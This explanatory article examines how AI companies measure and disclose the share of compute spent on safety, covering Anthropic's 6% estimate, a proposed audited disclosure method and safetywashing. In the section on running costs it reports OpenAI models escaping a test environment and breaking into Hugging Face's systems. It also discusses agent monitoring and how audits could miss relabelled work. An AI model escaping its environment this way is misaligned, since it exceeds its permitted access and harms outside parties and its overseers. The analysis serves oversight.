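In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026. Research and development compute is the chip time a company uses to build and study models, as opposed to serving customers. Anthropic can see how its own chips are used, which gives its estimate an advantage over outside guesses about staff and budgets.

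### How Anthropic counted

Anthropic calls its 6% figure conservative because the figure excludes two kinds of compute. When compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it toward capabilities, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report (Soni, 2026). Anthropic also left out its safeguard classifiers, the models that check a deployed AI system's inputs and outputs for misuse, IT之家 reported.

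The 6% figure would be lower as a share of all Anthropic's compute. Gan notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one leading laboratory devoted at least 73% of its compute spending to uses other than serving paying customers. If research and development took 73% of Anthropic's compute, 6% of that would be about 4.4% of the total.

One week is also a short sample, because the split can change quickly. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks while it tightened security, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, then pauses 30 units of training and leaves the chips idle. Its safety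 share rises from 6% to 8.6% (6 in 70) without any new safety work. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down.

Safety's share of the compute can differ from its share of the effort. If ten safety researchers use 1 unit of compute each and ten capabilities researchers use 15 units each, safety has half of the people and about 6% of the compute.

### A common method for disclosing compute

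Anthropic describes its measures as prototypes, and IT之家 reports that comparisons between laboratories would still need common methods and independent checks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (November 2026), proposes a method for all companies to use. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from capabilities research, which outsiders can't verify without knowing where the compute goes.

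Under the proposal, a company would log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would list the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the employee or customer responsible. Entries for research jobs would also record the code and datasets and link to any AI agent that started the job. Staff would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, then sort the jobs into capabilities and non-capabilities work, partly by hand and partly with AI. They would also estimate how much compute was idle.

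The company would then publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects. It would choose these projects at random, with a higher chance for those that used more compute. An independent auditor would verify the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also makes AI safer. They would therefore count a project that mainly improves safety and helps capabilities a little as capabilities, while Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it, leaves room to count it as safety. In another definition, Dean and Larsen allow non-capabilities research to have "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and they concede that a crisp definition is hard to give.

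Dean and Larsen's example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. Another 2% goes to customer use that the company feeds back into training, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 4% to other research, while 7% is idle. Dean and Larsen treat the other research as safety research, an assumption also used in the first three rows of the table.

| Counted as safety | Compared with | Safety share |
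|---|---|---|
| Other research (4) | All compute (100) | 4% |
| Other research (4) | All research (68) | 5.9% |
| Other research and classifiers (8) | All research and classifiers (72) | 11% |
| Half of the other research (2) | All research (68) | 2.9% |
| Other research and a tenth of capabilities research (10.4) | All research (68) | 15% |

The assumption could make the share too high. Westover and Sheffield define capabilities work for the same purpose, and their definition would let companies exclude some narrow product development as well as narrow safety work. If product work made up half of the other research, safety's share of research compute would be 2.9%. The assumption could also make the share too low, because safety research that helps capabilities is counted in the 64%. The table's 5.9% is close to Anthropic's 6%, but the breakdown is only an illustration, so it isn't independent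 evidence for that figure.

Dean and Larsen also show the same company after a slowdown. Capabilities research and the customer use that feeds it fall from 66% of compute to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to classifiers and 7 to other research. Safety's share of research compute rises from 5.9% to 37%. Compute for safety research nearly triples, but most of the rise in its share comes from the fall in total research compute.

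### Should mixed-purpose work count?

The classification of mixed-purpose work can change the safety share more than any other choice in the table. The example company does 16 times as much capabilities research as other research, so counting a tenth of its capabilities research as safety raises the share from 5.9% to 15%.

Training a model to follow what people mean makes it easier to sell, but some people want to count this training as safety work because it can also prevent harm. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a common form of the argument: a system that pursues exactly what someone asked for may do great damage to whatever the request left out, as happened to King Midas. Training a model to follow the intended meaning reduces that danger. Interpretability research can also serve both safety and performance. Finding out how a model represents a lie may help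 researchers catch it lying, and finding out why it fails at arithmetic may help them improve its arithmetic.

The main argument against counting preference training as safety work is that companies would do much of it anyway for profit, because customers pay for models that follow instructions. If it counted, a company could raise its safety share by improving its product. Ren and colleagues add that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences also makes it more capable.

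Part of this disagreement is about what the share should measure. If it is meant to measure how much work makes AI safer, it should include instruction-following. If it is meant to measure what companies do for safety beyond what the market rewards, it should exclude most instruction-following but include interpretability research that no customer would pay for, even if that research turns out to help capabilities. Dean and Larsen's rule would exclude both instruction-following and interpretability research that helps capabilities, because it is based on a project's effect on capabilities, whatever the motive. That makes sense if the goal is to slow AI down, but it makes their "other research" a poor measure of how hard a company is trying to make its systems safe.

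Ren and colleagues tried to replace such arguments with measurements. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. If B is the table of rescaled scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, then:

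capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' results. Ren and colleagues ranked the models by this score and by their scores on various safety tests, then calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and 0% means no relationship. They treated correlations below 40% as low.

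Two popular tests of alignment with human preferences were well above that line. MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, had a 78.7% correlation with capabilities. Chatbot Arena, in which people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, had a 62.1% correlation. The correlations with training compute were almost the same, at 79.8% and 61.5%. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that a company could train a bigger model, see its alignment scores rise and present this as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

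The study gives a good reason not to use these scores as evidence of safety work, but it is weaker evidence that preference training does nothing for safety. Both tests mostly reward helpful answers, and neither is designed to detect a model that deceives its overseers. The companies with the most compute may also have done the most preference training, in which case a correlation across models can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of preference training. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than today's best, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

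Ren and colleagues also found it difficult to predict which safety tests would track capabilities, so anyone who sorts a company's projects by reading descriptions of them may misclassify some. Other work is easier to separate, such as the methods they cite that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable.

### Do running costs count?

Monitoring can make a system safer without being research. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. The following month, OpenAI described a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin reports that the system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this.

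This 20% is measured against the compute being monitored, so it is not the share of a company's total compute that goes to safety. It is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its compute. If a company used 100 units of compute and monitored all of it this way, monitoring would add 20 units and make up 17% of the new total (20 of 120). If it monitored only a quarter of that compute, monitoring would add 5 units and make up just under 5% (5 of 105). Even that is nearly as large as Anthropic's 6%, though the two percentages have different denominators.

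There is a good case for counting monitoring as safety work, because it can stop harm directly, while a research project may lead nowhere. Anthropic screens every action of the roughly 30,000 agents on its main internal platform, according to Soni. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Many of the blocked decisions might have been harmless, but a company is surely taking more care if it screens its agents.

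Monitoring grows with the activity it covers. A company that doubled its riskiest training would also double its monitoring, and could report twice as much safety compute while taking more risk. If its engineers then made the monitors run equally well on half the compute, its safety share would fall. Listing monitoring separately, much as Dean and Larsen do with safeguard classifiers, avoids both problems.

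### Relabelling and auditing

The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scores 169. The 25% comes from a comparison with nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20–30% of capital costs.

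If such a target applied to research compute, Dean and Larsen's example company would need to use 17 of its 68 units for safety, and it uses only 4. It could move 13 units to new safety projects, or it could argue that a fifth of its existing capabilities research was safety research and change nothing else. It might not have to lie if those projects had mixed purposes, because it could choose whichever true description of each project mentioned safety.

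Westover and Sheffield would rather misclassify harmless work as capabilities research than leave capabilities research outside a limit. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which spares auditors many small disputes. Under such a strict rule, though, interpretability could count against the same limit as training a stronger model, which would give companies less reason to do it. They might drop some of the most useful safety research because it also improves capabilities.

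Auditors can more easily check how much compute a company uses than what the company uses it for. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Research that Gan reviews partly supports this. According to that research, chip monitoring can verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running one. An auditor with good access should therefore be able to find a large training run missing from the log. Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research.

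The random sample of projects would help detect mislabelling. If 10% of the compute labelled non-capabilities really belonged to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If readers recognised a mislabelled project only half the time, the chance of catching one would fall to 79%. If only 2% were mislabelled and readers recognised every case, the chance would be 45%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread relabelling but can easily miss a small amount, and it can't settle disagreements among experts about what a project is for.

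It also can't find work that is missing from the log. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about misclassification and compute outside the company, and they point out that both can happen without deliberate deception. They want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither, in a document that carries penalties for false reporting. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 law requires of large AI developers and later move to a document with stronger liability, such as a financial disclosure. Executives who could be punished for a false figure would have a reason to check it themselves.

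Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with extra measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of total compute, the error would be small enough to check that capabilities work had fallen from 66% to 20%, but too large to check a safety share, because the example company's other research takes only 4%.

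Confidentiality limits what the public can check, even when an auditor has seen everything. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like its compute share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests what the public might see. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Audits of mixed-purpose projects would probably have the same problem, because the details that show whether a project improves capabilities are often the ones a competitor could use.
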